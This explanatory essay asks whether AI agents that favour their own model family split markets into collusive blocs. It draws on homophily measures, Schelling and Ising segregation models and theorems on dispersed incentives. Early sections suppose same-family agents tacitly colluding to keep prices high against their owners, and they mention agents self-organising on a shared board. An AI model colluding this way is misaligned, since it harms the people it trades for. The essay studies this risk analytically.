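# Do AI agents that prefer their own kind form collusive clusters, and can dispersed incentives prevent it?

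## The question and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over several steps, often on behalf of a person or a company. Agents increasingly have to interact with other agents. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI developer Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The agents posted listings, looked for matches, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

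Every agent in that market ran on one of Anthropic's own Claude models. Suppose instead a market open to all comers, where some agents run on Claude, some on Qwen and some on Gemma. Each of these lines of models is a model family. A seller's agent with six interested buyers must pick one to answer first, and a buyer's agent must pick sellers to approach. If agents tend to pick their own family, the market might split into blocs, and the blocs might start keeping prices up at the expense of the people the agents serve. ("Prefer" and "pick" describe a regularity in what agents do and imply no feeling behind it.)

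In a mathematical model of residential segregation, strong preference for similar neighbours produces large one-colour clusters, and incentives spread evenly over the map suppress them. The question is whether either result holds for AI agents.

### Four claims in one worry

The worry about the market joins four claims:

1. **Preference.** Agents deal with their own family more often than chance would produce.
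2. **Clustering.** This preference splits the interaction network, the graph of who deals with whom, into clusters: sets of agents with many links inside and few links out.
3. **Collusion.** The agents in a cluster coordinate for their own benefit, at the expense of those they are meant to serve or compete for.
4. **Prevention.** Incentives spread evenly over the network stop this from happening.

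People easily run these together, but each can hold while the next one fails.

Agents can prefer their own kind without forming clusters. For example, every buyer's agent might choose by price and favour its own family only when two offers are exactly equal. Equal offers are rare, so agents would still trade across the whole market. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats same-label preference as necessary but not sufficient for factions, and measures the two separately.

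Clusters can also form when their members have nothing to gain. When those researchers showed agents one another's family labels, mixed groups split along the labels, and their success rate on strictly cooperative tasks fell from 96% to 81%.

Finally, clusters might collude and dispersed incentives might still fail to help. For example, the sellers' agents of one family might all keep their prices high by watching and matching each other's public listings. This is tacit collusion, which needs no explicit agreement. If every agent then received a bonus for dealing outside its family, these agents would sell to buyers of every family, and the cluster would vanish from the map of deals, but prices would stay high. Sellers from several families could collude in the same way, so collusion could appear even in a market where the first two claims are false.

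### How an agent comes by its partners

A preference can shape a network only if something in the system acts on it, so how agents are brought together matters. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. Two or more agents make up a multi-agent system once one can affect what another does or knows, whether through a message, a structured request to a program or a shared file.

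In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance which agents work together. For example, a router agent reads a customer's query, passes it to a specialist agent and takes no further part. An agent's preference for its own family has no effect on which agents it works with, though it could still affect how it judges their work.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job and delegates the parts, as coding tools do when they start several worker agents in parallel. When an orchestrator assigns the work, the workers' preferences have little effect, but a bias in the orchestrator could be enough to sort the whole network.

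The remaining arrangement leaves the choice to each agent, as in Project Deal. Del Giudice and colleagues also did this in their games, where each agent chose two peers to receive its message in each round. Such contact can also arise without planning. They describe an incident, reported by the AI evaluator METR, in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board.

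The segregation model is most relevant where agents choose their partners freely, which is not yet the usual case in business. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that they rarely connected agents to one another by design. Where several agents worked in stages, often only one was active at a time. But consumers' own agents were beginning to use companies' services, and agents on the open internet already deal with counterparties that nobody vouches for.

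### Homophily and two things that look like it

Sociologists call the tendency of like to associate with like homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of decades of research on friendship, marriage and work, distinguishes baseline homophily, the amount of same-group contact that group sizes alone would produce, from inbreeding homophily, which is any contact beyond that amount. Only inbreeding homophily bears on the worry about agents, so from here on "homophily" means a tendency to interact more with similar agents than their share of the population would produce.

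**Market share** is the first thing that can look like a preference for one's own kind. Suppose a market has 20 agents, of which 12 run on family X, 3 on family Y and 5 on others. If an agent picks a partner at random, the chance that the partner belongs to its own group is (n − 1)/(N − 1), where n is the size of the group and N is the size of the population. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) uses this baseline. For an agent of family X, the chance is 11/19, or 58%, so most of X's deals would stay inside the family even without any preference.

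A standard correction is Coleman's index, which *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) writes as

(H − f) / (1 − f),

where H is the share of a group's links that stay inside the group and f is the group's share of the population. In a small market the exact baseline (n − 1)/(N − 1) can stand in for f. The index is 0 when links fall as chance would have them and 1 when every link stays inside. If X's agents make 79% of their deals with one another, the index is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. Family Y, whose chance level is only 2/19, reaches the same 0.5 with 55% of its deals inside. So 58% is no evidence of homophily in X, while the slightly lower 55% is strong evidence of it in Y. This is why Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, call the raw share of same-group links unreliable for comparing networks of different composition. Project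 Deal is the extreme case. All its deals were between Claude models, and they could not have been otherwise.

The index adjusts for a group's size but not for how active its members are, as *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* points out. Even if agents form more ties within their group than would be expected by chance, that doesn't prove they prefer their own kind. McPherson and colleagues count homophily caused by shared organisations or correlated traits as inbreeding homophily, and agents of one family might meet more often because one supplier hosts them on one platform. To isolate preference, a test has to offer every agent the same pool of candidates.

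**Growing alike after meeting** is the other process that can be mistaken for a preference for one's own kind. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with the parental question of whether Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him, or because the two became friends through a shared taste for thrills, in which case stopping Joey would not stop Ian. They show that when an unrecorded trait drives both the friendship and the behaviour, observation alone cannot in general distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them requires strong assumptions or a record of the trait.

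Both selection and influence seem to occur among AI agents. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, studied a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social network whose roughly 70,000 members were all chatbots. They scored each agent's weekly posts on a scale from masculine-coded to feminine-coded language. They found evidence of selection, as new follow links formed more readily between agents with similar scores, and of influence, as an agent's score then drifted towards the average of the accounts it followed. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which examined the same platform, found that when agents followed an account, they were already on average 1.91 times as similar to it as to a random account, so later influence cannot explain all of the similarity.

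Model family is easier to study than writing style. A Gemma agent that trades with a Qwen agent remains a Gemma agent, so influence cannot turn a link between different families into a same-family link. Influence can still make agents behave alike, such as when two agents quote similar prices after a long exchange, and a researcher who infers blocs from agreement has to account for this.

### Schelling's checkerboard

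*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), by the economist Thomas Schelling, models how preference might turn into clusters. Chips of two kinds are scattered at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with about a third of the squares empty. In the basic version, a chip is "content" if at least half its neighbours, the chips on the eight surrounding squares, are of its own kind. A discontented chip moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, regardless of how others will move later. Play continues until every chip is content.

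A board of 15 squares is enough to see the mechanism. B is a blue chip, R a red one and a dot an empty square:

```
before          after
B B . R R       B B R R R
B . R R B       B B . R .
B B . . R       B B . . R
```

At the start, only the blue chip on the right-hand edge is discontented, because all four of its neighbours are red. It moves to the gap on the left, where five of its six neighbours are blue, since the other three empty squares would leave it outnumbered again. This makes the red chip in the middle of the board discontented, because two of its five neighbours are now red, where before it was two of four. It moves up one square, where two of its four neighbours are red, and play ends. The number of adjacent pairs of unlike chips has fallen from six to two, although every chip would have been content with an even mix.

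The same thing happened on the full board. At first, 43 of the 138 chips were discontented, and like neighbours made up 53% of all neighbours for one kind and 46% for the other. In one run, these shares rose to about 83% and 80%. The number of chips with no unlike neighbours rose from 13 to 54.

How much segregation results depends on how many like neighbours agents demand and on the rules for moving. When agents required about a third of their neighbours to be like them, Schelling found slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one. When they required half, there were four or more. Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, simulated 54 variants of the model and found ten that stayed mixed however strongly agents preferred their own kind. In these variants, agents typically searched only nearby and either moved without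 checking the new site or soon gave up looking.

Inferring preferences from clusters is even riskier. Schelling warned that aggregate patterns usually don't reveal individual motives, and he set aside organised discrimination and income differences, which also separate people. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America arose. If a market of agents split by family, the cause would be similarly uncertain.

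### The Ising model, and why physicists joined the two

The Ising model comes from physics and describes a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that each point either up or down. Two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, and arrangements with less energy are more probable. This difference in probability shrinks as the temperature rises, so mismatched neighbours are rare at low temperatures and the spins point almost at random at very high ones.

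The change between the two is sharp. Stauffer (2007) explains in *Social applications of two-dimensional Ising models* that on a square grid it happens at a temperature of about 2.27, measured in units of the interaction between neighbours. Below that temperature, most spins line up in one direction, while above it they form only small patches. One version of the model fixes the numbers of up and down spins and lets spins trade places. At low temperature, it settles into two large domains, one of each kind. This version is a closer match for a city or a market of agents, where members keep their colour but change their position.

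Schelling's board is nearly the same model, with colours in place of spins. Temperature then measures tolerance towards the other group. Schelling's rules correspond roughly to temperature zero, because a satisfied chip never moves and a dissatisfied one moves only to a place that satisfies it.

The comparison showed that Schelling's rules do not produce large domains on large boards, which a board of 208 squares could hardly have shown. By Stauffer's account, nobody saw this clearly for 35 years. Once every chip is content, movement stops and the patches stay small. A little randomness keeps chips moving, so that patches can merge and grow. F. L. Jones had obtained large domains this way in 1985, in a paper that few noticed. Too much randomness breaks the domains up again.

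Physicists had overlooked Schelling's paper for nearly three decades. They could add a method to it, because statistical physics derives large-scale behaviour from small-scale rules. One can assign a probability to every possible arrangement of the board and ask which kinds of arrangement together have nearly all the probability, rather than playing out one board after another. The theorems on clustering and on dispersed incentives both answer a question of this form.

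## How strong homophily produces large clusters

Schelling's model stops once every agent is content, but the theorems need a process that never stops. Zhao and Randall (2021), in *A Heterogeneous Schelling Model for Wealth Disparity and its Effect on Segregation*, define one on a triangular lattice, a grid on which every site has six neighbours. The lattice wraps round at its edges, so it has no border, and n agents fill all n sites. Each agent is permanently red or blue, so the number of each colour is fixed. The full model also has incentive sites, which reward some agents for standing on them. Without these, the only parameter governing the process is the homophily bias λ, which is 1 when agents have no preference and larger when they prefer their own colour.

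At each step, the process picks two agents at random from anywhere on the lattice. If one has a neighbours of its own colour and the other has b, they swap places with probability λ^−(a+b). At λ = 1, every proposed swap goes ahead. At λ = 2, two agents with three like neighbours each swap once in 64 proposals on average, and two with six like neighbours each swap once in 4,096. Unlike in Schelling's model, the probability of a move doesn't depend on the neighbours an agent would have afterwards. When λ is above 1, agents tend to leave mixed surroundings sooner than uniform ones.

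In the long run, the probability of finding any particular arrangement σ settles at a fixed value, wherever the process started. These values make up the stationary distribution:

π(σ) = λ^(−h(σ)) / Z.

Here h(σ) is the number of links between unlike neighbours, and Z is the sum of λ^(−h) over all arrangements, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula holds because a swap that removes k such links is λ^k times as likely as the reverse swap.

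A square board of 16 agents, with links only to the agents directly above, below, left and right, is enough to try the formula out:

```
mixed         sorted
B R B B       B B B B
R R B R       B B B B
B B R R       R R R R
R B B R       R R R R
```

The mixed arrangement has 14 unlike links and the sorted one has 4, so the sorted one is λ^10 times as probable. At λ = 1.01 that is a factor of 1.10, and at λ = 2 it is 1,024.

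Even so, the board may not usually be sorted, because mixed arrangements far outnumber sorted ones. Eight blue and eight red agents have 12,870 possible arrangements, and only four of them have as few as 4 unlike links. At λ = 1.01, those four have a combined probability of less than 0.04%. At λ = 2, they have the same weight as 4,096 arrangements like the mixed one.

The same trade-off applies on a large lattice. A triangular lattice of n agents has 3n links, and in a random mix of equal numbers about half of them join unlike agents. A random mix is therefore less probable than a sorted arrangement by a factor of about λ^(1.5n), but there are about 2^n random mixes. At λ = 1.01 the factor is only 1.015^n, so the random mixes together are far more probable than the sorted arrangements, but at λ = 2 it is 2.83^n and they are less probable. A proof must also account for arrangements made of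 many small patches, which have fewer unlike links than a random mix and still far outnumber the sorted arrangements.

### What counts as a large cluster

Cannon, Daymude and colleagues (2018), in *A Local Stochastic Algorithm for Separation in Heterogeneous Self-Organizing Particle Systems*, give a definition that rules small patches out. Their subject is swarms of simple particles that rearrange themselves by local rules, but the definition suits any agents of two colours on a lattice. An arrangement is segregated if it contains a region R, not necessarily in one piece, such that

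1. at most β√n links join an agent inside R to an agent outside it,
2. at least a share 1 − δ of the agents inside R are red, and
3. at most a share δ of the agents outside R are red.

The number β limits the length of the boundary, and δ, which must be below 1/2, limits how many agents may be on the wrong side.

Because the test compares the number of unlike links with √n, clusters pass only if they grow with the population. On a square board of 100 by 100, √n is 100. If one half is red and the other blue, 100 links cross the boundary, or 1 × √n. A board of 1,000 by 1,000 split the same way also has 1 × √n unlike links. If the boards are instead coloured in alternating blocks of 5 by 5, the smaller has 3,800 unlike links, or 38 × √n, and the larger has 398,000, or 398 × √n. Blocks of a fixed size therefore fail the test on a large enough board, whatever the value of β.

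Zhao and Randall's printed definition appears to omit one of these conditions. It requires R to have a short boundary and contain all but δn of the red agents, but it doesn't limit the number of blue agents inside R. If R is the whole lattice, it has no boundary and contains every red agent, so every arrangement would count as segregated. Zhao and Randall evidently meant to include the limit, because they describe δ as the tolerance for the other colour within the red region. The limit is also necessary for their theorem that segregated arrangements are extremely improbable under dispersed incentives, since that cannot be true of all arrangements at once.

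### The Peierls argument

The proofs of segregation use a Peierls argument, a method from the physics of magnets. They match each unsegregated arrangement with a more probable one, then show that not too many unsegregated arrangements share the same match.

In *Clustering and Mixing Times for Segregation Models on Z2*, Bhakta, Miracle and Randall describe the simplest case, in which a long boundary between the colours runs right across a city. Reversing the colour of everyone on one side removes the boundary. If it crossed L links, the new arrangement is λ^L times as probable as the old one. But many old arrangements lead to the same new one, because the boundary could have taken many routes. On a triangular lattice, a boundary turns left or right after each link it crosses, so it has at most 2^L routes from a given starting point. Together, the old arrangements with that starting point are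 at most (2/λ)^L times as probable as the new one. If λ is above 2, this ratio shrinks exponentially as L grows, while the number of possible starting points grows too slowly to offset it.

Reversing colours also changes how many agents there are of each colour, which the swap process does not allow, and a real arrangement may have hundreds of separate patches. Cannon and colleagues handle both problems:

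1. Start with an arrangement that is not segregated. Its colour boundaries must cross more than β√n links in total, even if one ignores patches that hold a small share of the agents. Otherwise it would have met the definition.
2. Reverse the colours patch by patch until these boundaries are gone and nearly everyone has the same colour. If this removes L unlike links, the probability rises by a factor of λ^L.
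3. Recolour agents column by column until the original numbers are back. This creates one new front between the colours. Its length is of order √n, so it cancels only part of the gain if β is large enough.
4. Count the arrangements that could have led to this result. The patches could have been anywhere, so the proof connects them to the outer edge with lines called bridges, and one continuous tour can then record all the boundaries. The count comes to about C^L at most, where C = 4^((1+3δ)/(4δ)).
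5. Compare C^L with λ^L. If λ is greater than C, the unsegregated arrangements have a combined probability that shrinks exponentially in √n.

The base C is smallest when δ is as large as the definition allows. As δ approaches 1/2, C approaches 4^(5/4), or about 5.66.

### From weak bias to strong

Cannon and colleagues prove that if λ (γ in their notation) is above 5.66, a large system is almost certain to be segregated for some β and δ. Their theorem also requires a second bias, towards having neighbours of any colour, because their particles can otherwise drift apart into empty space. This can't happen on a full lattice, which has no empty space.

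Just above the bound, the guarantee is weak because δ is barely below 1/2, so a "red" region might be only slightly more than half red. To guarantee regions that are 90% one colour by the same formula, λ must be about 90. Cannon and colleagues attribute these numbers to their method of proof. In their simulations, 50 particles of each colour separated clearly at a bias of 4.

By contrast, they prove that segregation is extremely improbable under weak bias, when λ lies between 79/81 and 81/79 (roughly 0.975 to 1.025) and δ is small enough. This range includes λ = 1.01, where agents do prefer their own colour. The proof cuts the lattice into many small diamonds. In a segregated arrangement, at least one diamond would have to contain far less than its fair share of one colour. When bias is this weak, same-colour links add little to the probability of such a lopsided diamond, while vastly more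 of the diamond's possible arrangements are evenly mixed.

Neither theorem covers λ = 2, but exact results for the Ising model do. *Urban and Scientific Segregation* (Stauffer and Schulze, 2007) gives the model's exact temperature threshold on the square lattice, which corresponds to λ = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. On the triangular lattice the exact value is lower, √3 or about 1.73, because each agent has six neighbours instead of four. A bias of 2 therefore produces large clusters on the triangular lattice but only small patches on the square one. This is consistent with Zhao and Randall's simulation, in which a triangular lattice without incentives was visibly segregated after five million steps at λ = 2. So predicting clustering from a measured preference also requires knowing how many partners each agent has.

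Bhakta and colleagues found the same contrast between weak and strong bias earlier, for a wider range of preferences. In their model, residents may care about neighbours several houses away, and some houses may be empty. Weak bias leaves the city integrated whatever form the preference takes. Strong bias segregates it if every additional neighbour of their own kind makes residents more content, or if residents demand that somewhat more than half of their neighbours be of their own kind. Bhakta and colleagues have no such proof for demands below one half, and their simulations suggest that the contrast may disappear there.

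Their city is also open, meaning that residents can leave and newcomers of either colour can replace them. If bias is strong, the whole city ends up one colour. Strong homophily among AI agents could similarly produce a monoculture instead of rival blocs if owners switched to whichever model family their trading partners used. Two clusters can last only if the numbers of each colour stay roughly fixed, as they do in the swap process.

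### Why some randomness helps

All these theorems concern processes with some noise, in which agents occasionally move against their preferences. Stauffer and Schulze show why Schelling's patches stay small without noise. If each member of a blue cluster has at least four blue agents among its eight neighbours, they are all content, and the cluster will never dissolve from within. A straight stripe at least two rows deep also freezes, because an agent on its edge has five like neighbours out of eight and no reason to leave.

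Jones added the noise by removing a few residents at random and filling the vacancies with people who would be content there. Stauffer and Schulze describe adding it by letting content residents sometimes move anyway, as people do when they lose a job or marry. Large domains then form very slowly.

In the swap process, λ controls both the preference and the noise. Raising it makes sorted arrangements more likely in the long run, but it also makes agents move less. At λ = 100, two agents with one like neighbour each would swap only once in 10,000 proposals. A very strong preference can therefore leave a system stuck in small patches for a long time, even though its stationary distribution is almost entirely on arrangements with large clusters.

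The theorems do not establish how long this takes. Cannon and colleagues could not prove a useful limit on the time their process needs to reach its stationary distribution. In their 68-million-step simulation of 100 particles, most of the sorting happened in the first million steps. Bhakta and colleagues prove that at strong bias their open city takes exponentially long to change from mostly red to mostly blue, but they point out that the first large cluster may still appear quickly. However, Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals*, object that some noisy models spend an exponential number of steps in moderately segregated states before reaching the total segregation that the stationary distribution predicts. A market that lasts a week could end before it leaves those intermediate states.

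### When more intolerance means less segregation

Immorlica and colleagues therefore study a rule without noise, as Schelling did. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) do the same in *Digital Morphogenesis via Schelling Segregation*, with the agents on a ring. Each agent looks at the w nearest agents on either side and is content if at least a share τ of this neighbourhood, including itself, is its own colour. Two discontented agents of opposite colours swap places if neither ends up with fewer neighbours of its own colour. The table gives the length of the resulting runs (unbroken stretches of one colour) when w is large and the ring is much larger.

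| Share of own colour demanded (τ) | Final pattern on the ring |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.353 | Hardly anyone moves, and runs stay short |
| Between about 0.353 and 0.5 | Runs grow exponentially with w, but get shorter as τ rises |
| Exactly 0.5 | Runs are at most of order w² |
| Above 0.5 | All agents of each colour end up in a single run |

Agents that demand 50% of their own colour end up less segregated than agents that demand 40%. Agents start in a random arrangement, so when neighbourhoods are large, nearly every neighbourhood starts close to an even mix, and an agent that demands 40% is almost always content. Segregation starts in the few places where one colour happens to be rare. Agents of the rare colour leave, which makes others of that colour discontented, and the one-colour stretch grows until it meets a stretch of the opposite colour. Because these starting places are far apart,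 the stretches get very long. When agents demand 50%, many are discontented from the start, so many small stretches form and soon block one another.

Immorlica and colleagues prove a similar result in two dimensions, where an agent's neighbourhood is a square that extends w sites in each direction and a discontented agent changes colour instead of moving. If agents demand that a share (1 − ε)/2 of their neighbours have their own colour, for some small ε, the expected radius of the one-colour region around a random site is at least e^(cε²w²) for some positive constant c. The regions therefore grow very rapidly as w increases, and they shrink as the demand approaches one half. Low demands also limit segregation, as earlier work by Barmpalias and colleagues had shown that almost no agent ever changes colour when the demand is below one quarter.

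These regions are large in a different sense from the clusters in the noisy model. Their size depends on w and ε but not on the size of the board, so on a big enough board they would fail the √n test, as the 5-by-5 blocks do. In a market of a few hundred agents, the distinction could disappear because a single region might be larger than the whole market. However, the theorem applies only to boards much larger than the regions.

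## How dispersed incentives break up clusters in the model

With homophily alone, a bias of λ = 2 sorts a triangular lattice into large one-colour clusters. In Zhao and Randall's full model, each agent is permanently rich or poor as well as red or blue. Some positions are incentive sites, which attract poor agents of either colour but do not affect rich ones. Zhao and Randall call these urban sites, and they represent amenities such as bus stops, which matter most to people with little money.

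The long-run probability of an arrangement σ is now

π(σ) = λ^(−h(σ)) γ^(p(σ)) / Z.

As before, h(σ) is the number of links between unlike neighbours. The new term p(σ) is the number of poor agents on incentive sites, and γ is the incentive strength, which is 1 when the sites attract nobody. Each poor agent on an incentive site multiplies an arrangement's relative probability by γ. To match, the swap rule divides the probability of a swap by a further factor of γ for each of the two chosen agents that is poor and already on an incentive site.

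Whether incentives work against homophily depends on where the sites are. Take the square board of 16 agents again, with eight red agents who are all poor and eight blue agents who are all rich. Let the first and third rows be incentive sites:

```
                 sorted        striped
incentive row    R R R R       R R R R
                 R R R R       B B B B
incentive row    B B B B       R R R R
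                 B B B B       B B B B
```

The sorted arrangement has 4 unlike links, but half of its eight poor agents are off the incentive sites. The striped arrangement has all eight on incentive sites and 12 unlike links. The striped arrangement is therefore γ^4/λ^8 times as probable as the sorted one, and the two are equally probable when γ = λ². If λ = 2, they are equally probable at an incentive of γ = 4, and the striped arrangement is 39 times as probable at γ = 10.

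If the incentive sites are instead the top two rows, homophily and the incentive both favour the sorted arrangement with the red agents on top, which has 4 unlike links and puts all eight poor agents on incentive sites. Sorting then requires hardly any homophily. Even at λ = 1, an incentive of 200 keeps all eight red agents in the top two rows about 75% of the time.

### Central sites gather one colour

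Most of Zhao and Randall's simulations use a population in which poverty is concentrated among red agents. Poor red agents make up 40% of the population, rich red agents 10%, rich blue agents 40% and poor blue agents 10%. Incentive sites make up 46% of all positions.

Suppose these sites form one block in the centre and the incentive is strong enough to fill it with poor agents. Four in five poor agents are red, so even without homophily the centre would be about 80% red and the rest of the lattice about 76% blue. Because the centre has a short boundary, the lattice would count as segregated under Cannon and colleagues' definition with a tolerance δ of 0.25.

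Zhao and Randall prove two theorems about central sites. Under the first, strong homophily combined with strong incentives makes the lattice almost certain to be segregated, with poor agents occupying nearly every incentive site. The theorem requires very large biases. At δ = 0.025, λ must exceed about 3 million and γ must exceed 2^2580.

The second theorem covers weak homophily. If the centre has just enough room for the poor and very few blue agents are poor, the centre fills almost entirely with poor red agents while the area around it stays integrated. In this case, incentives alone produce the cluster. The theorem can apply only if red agents are a minority, which excludes the simulated population, and only if λ is below about 1.014. The effect is more general, as the 80% figure shows.

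This result depends on one colour having more poor agents than the other. When Zhao and Randall simulated a population with equal numbers of poor red and poor blue agents, roughly equal numbers of each occupied the centre.

### Dispersed sites pull a cluster apart

In the dispersed version, the incentive sites form a grid of streets, each one position wide, around small blocks of ordinary positions. Any large region therefore contains incentive sites in proportion to its size.

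Suppose the simulated population were sorted into a red half and a blue half. Each half would contain incentive sites amounting to 23% of all positions. Poor red agents are 40% of the population, more than enough to fill the sites in the red half. Poor blue agents are only 10%, so sites amounting to 13% of all positions would have no poor agent on them, while poor red agents amounting to 17% of the population would have no site. Compared with an arrangement that fills every site, the sorted one loses a factor of γ^(0.13n). Recovering it requires poor red agents to move into the blue half, which breaks up the clusters.

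Zhao and Randall's main theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let c be the share of positions that are incentive sites, q the share of agents who are poor, r the share who are red and b the share who are both poor and blue. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The incentive sites divide the lattice evenly, and c stays constant as the lattice grows. Zhao and Randall add that a similar proof works for small separate groups of sites, provided that the number of groups grows in proportion to n.
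2. Few blue agents are poor: b < b\*, where b\* = min(c, q) − (r + δ)c − 2δ.
3. The incentive is strong enough: γ^(b\* − b) > λ^(2c) × 64^((3δ+1)/(4δ)).
4. The number of agents, n, is large enough.

Under these conditions, the probability that the lattice is segregated at tolerance δ is at most ξ^n, for some constant ξ below 1.

Zhao and Randall show that the second condition implies unequal poverty, meaning that the ratio of poor blue to poor red agents must be lower than the ratio of blue to red agents overall. If poor red and poor blue agents each made up 25% of the population, each half of the sorted lattice would have enough poor agents of its own colour to fill its 23%. Poor agents would then fill every incentive site, and no value of γ would disfavour the sorted arrangement. Dispersed incentives therefore break up colour clusters only if colour and the second trait are correlated.

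The number of sites matters for the same reason. For the simulated population, with δ close to zero, the second condition holds only if incentive sites make up between 20% and 80% of all positions. Below 20%, the few poor blue agents can fill every site in the blue half. Above 80%, the red half has enough sites for all the poor red agents, so they don't need to leave it.

### How strong the incentive must be

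For the simulated population, b = 0.10, r = 0.50, q = 0.50 and c = 0.46. At δ = 0.025,

b\* = 0.46 − 0.525 × 0.46 − 0.05 = 0.1685,

which leaves b\* − b = 0.0685. The exponent of 64 is 1.075/0.1, or 10.75, and 64^10.75 is 2^64.5. The third condition is therefore

γ^0.0685 > λ^0.92 × 2^64.5,

or, after raising both sides to the power 1/0.0685,

γ > λ^13.4 × 2^941.6.

Even without the factor for homophily, this number has 284 digits. A different tolerance would not help much, because 0.025 is already close to the most favourable value, and above about 0.053 the second condition fails.

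The simulations used an incentive of 200. Zhao and Randall take this gap as a sign that "our bounds are likely not tight", and much of the slack comes from how their proof counts arrangements. The proof is a Peierls argument, so it has to limit how many segregated arrangements can lead to the same more probable one. It allows for a boundary between rich and poor that could cross every link on the lattice, which gives a limit of about 2^(64.5n). But this population has only about 2^(1.72n) possible arrangements in total. Using that total as the limit, with the rest of the proof unchanged, reduces the requirement to about λ^13.4 × 2^25. The second factor is about 36 million, still far above 200.

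The exponent of λ appears to need a correction in the other direction. Zhao and Randall estimate the number of new unlike links from the lengths of the blocks' edges, but on a triangular lattice a position on a straight edge has two neighbours across it. Replacing 2c by 4c would be safe, and would change λ^13.4 to about λ^27. Neither correction affects the theorem's main conclusion, that a strong enough dispersed incentive prevents large clusters, but both show that the formula is a poor guide to how strong the incentive must be.

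The simulations are the better guide to that. Each run started from random positions and lasted five million steps.

| Incentive sites | γ | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 1 | 2 | Segregated |
| Central | 200 | 1.01 | Mostly poor red agents in the centre, integrated outside |
| Central | 200 | 2 | Segregated, with mostly poor red agents in the centre |
| Dispersed | 200 | 1.01 | Integrated |
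| Dispersed | 200 | 2 | Much less segregated than with central sites, but more than at λ = 1.01 |

Zhao and Randall present these results as pictures of the final arrangement, without a numerical measure of segregation. The pictures don't show whether the process had finished. At γ = 200, two poor agents on incentive sites swap 40,000 times less often than they otherwise would. If each also has three like neighbours and λ = 2, they swap once in 2.56 million proposals. A mixed final picture could therefore mean that the long-run distribution is mixed, or that poor agents reached incentive sites early and then barely moved from their random starting pattern. The runs with central incentives did segregate in the same number of steps, but they don't show which explanation is right, because filling the centre with poor agents makes it 80% red without any sorting by colour.

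### The incentive has to keep up with homophily

Zhao and Randall summarise their result as integration "no matter how strong homophily preferences are". The theorem applies to every λ, but the incentive it requires grows as a power of λ, so no fixed incentive is guaranteed to work against every degree of homophily.

The same is true of attracting poor agents to the dispersed sites in the first place. With central sites, a large enough γ fills them at any λ, because homophily does not work against it. With dispersed sites, Zhao and Randall's formal condition requires γ to exceed λ^(6/ε) times a large constant, where ε is the permitted shortfall in poor agents on the sites, as a share of the population. For a shortfall of 5%, λ^(6/ε) is λ^120. This condition is much stronger than the one they describe in their text, which is that γ is larger than λ.

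These are conditions under which a proof works, and weaker incentives might be enough. A simpler model gives an exact threshold. Fernández, González-Navarrete and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of phase transitions in staggered magnetic systems*, study an Ising model on a square lattice divided like a chessboard into cells of L₁ by L₂ positions. A magnetic field of strength H favours one colour in the "white" cells and the other colour in the "black" cells, while neighbours prefer to match with strength J. They cite an earlier result that the energetically best arrangement changes at

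H = 2J/L₁ + 2J/L₂.

Below this value, every position has the same colour in the best arrangements, despite the field. Above it, each cell takes the colour the field favours there.

Clusters can survive when the incentives are below the threshold. *Phase transition in ferromagnetic Ising model with a cell-board external field* (González-Navarrete, Pechersky and Yambartsev, 2014) proves that in this case, if the temperature is low enough, one colour can dominate the entire lattice. Every position is then more likely than not to have that colour, including positions in cells where the field favours the other. The dispersed field reduces the energy needed to form boundaries between colours, but not to zero, so large one-colour regions remain stable.

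In that model positions can change colour, but the comparison carries over to agents who swap places. Suppose half the agents are poor and red, the other half are rich and blue, and the white cells are incentive sites. Sorting the agents into two large regions then leaves half the incentive sites without a poor agent, while filling every site creates a colour boundary around every cell. The second arrangement is more probable if

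γ > λ^(4/L₁ + 4/L₂).

For square cells, this gives the following thresholds:

| Size of each cell | Threshold | At λ = 3 | At λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | λ^8 | 6,561 | 100 million |
| 2 × 2 | λ^4 | 81 | 10,000 |
| 4 × 4 | λ² | 9 | 100 |
| 8 × 8 | λ | 3 | 10 |

The table compares individual arrangements and ignores how many there are of each kind, so it is most reliable when both biases are strong. The effect of more noise is only partly known. Fernández and colleagues conjecture that no colour can dominate at any temperature once the field reaches the threshold, and they prove this for fields of at least 4J, whatever the size of the cells.

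The thresholds are also higher when incentives are spread more finely. Small cells create many boundaries between unlike neighbours, and only a strong incentive can outweigh them. Large cells need a much weaker incentive but leave larger one-colour groups.

### Small groups can remain

Those leftover groups count as integration under Zhao and Randall's theorem, because one-colour cells of a fixed size do not meet the √n test for segregation on a large lattice. Yet the 36 interior agents in an 8-by-8 cell have no neighbours of a different colour.

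Something similar can happen in Zhao and Randall's own layout. When 46% of the positions are incentive sites, the blocks between the streets are about three positions wide. If rich blue agents occupy a 3-by-3 block, the agent in the middle has six blue neighbours. If poor red agents occupy the streets, they form an unbroken chain across the lattice. Both patterns are compatible with the theorem, which rules out a large, compact red district.

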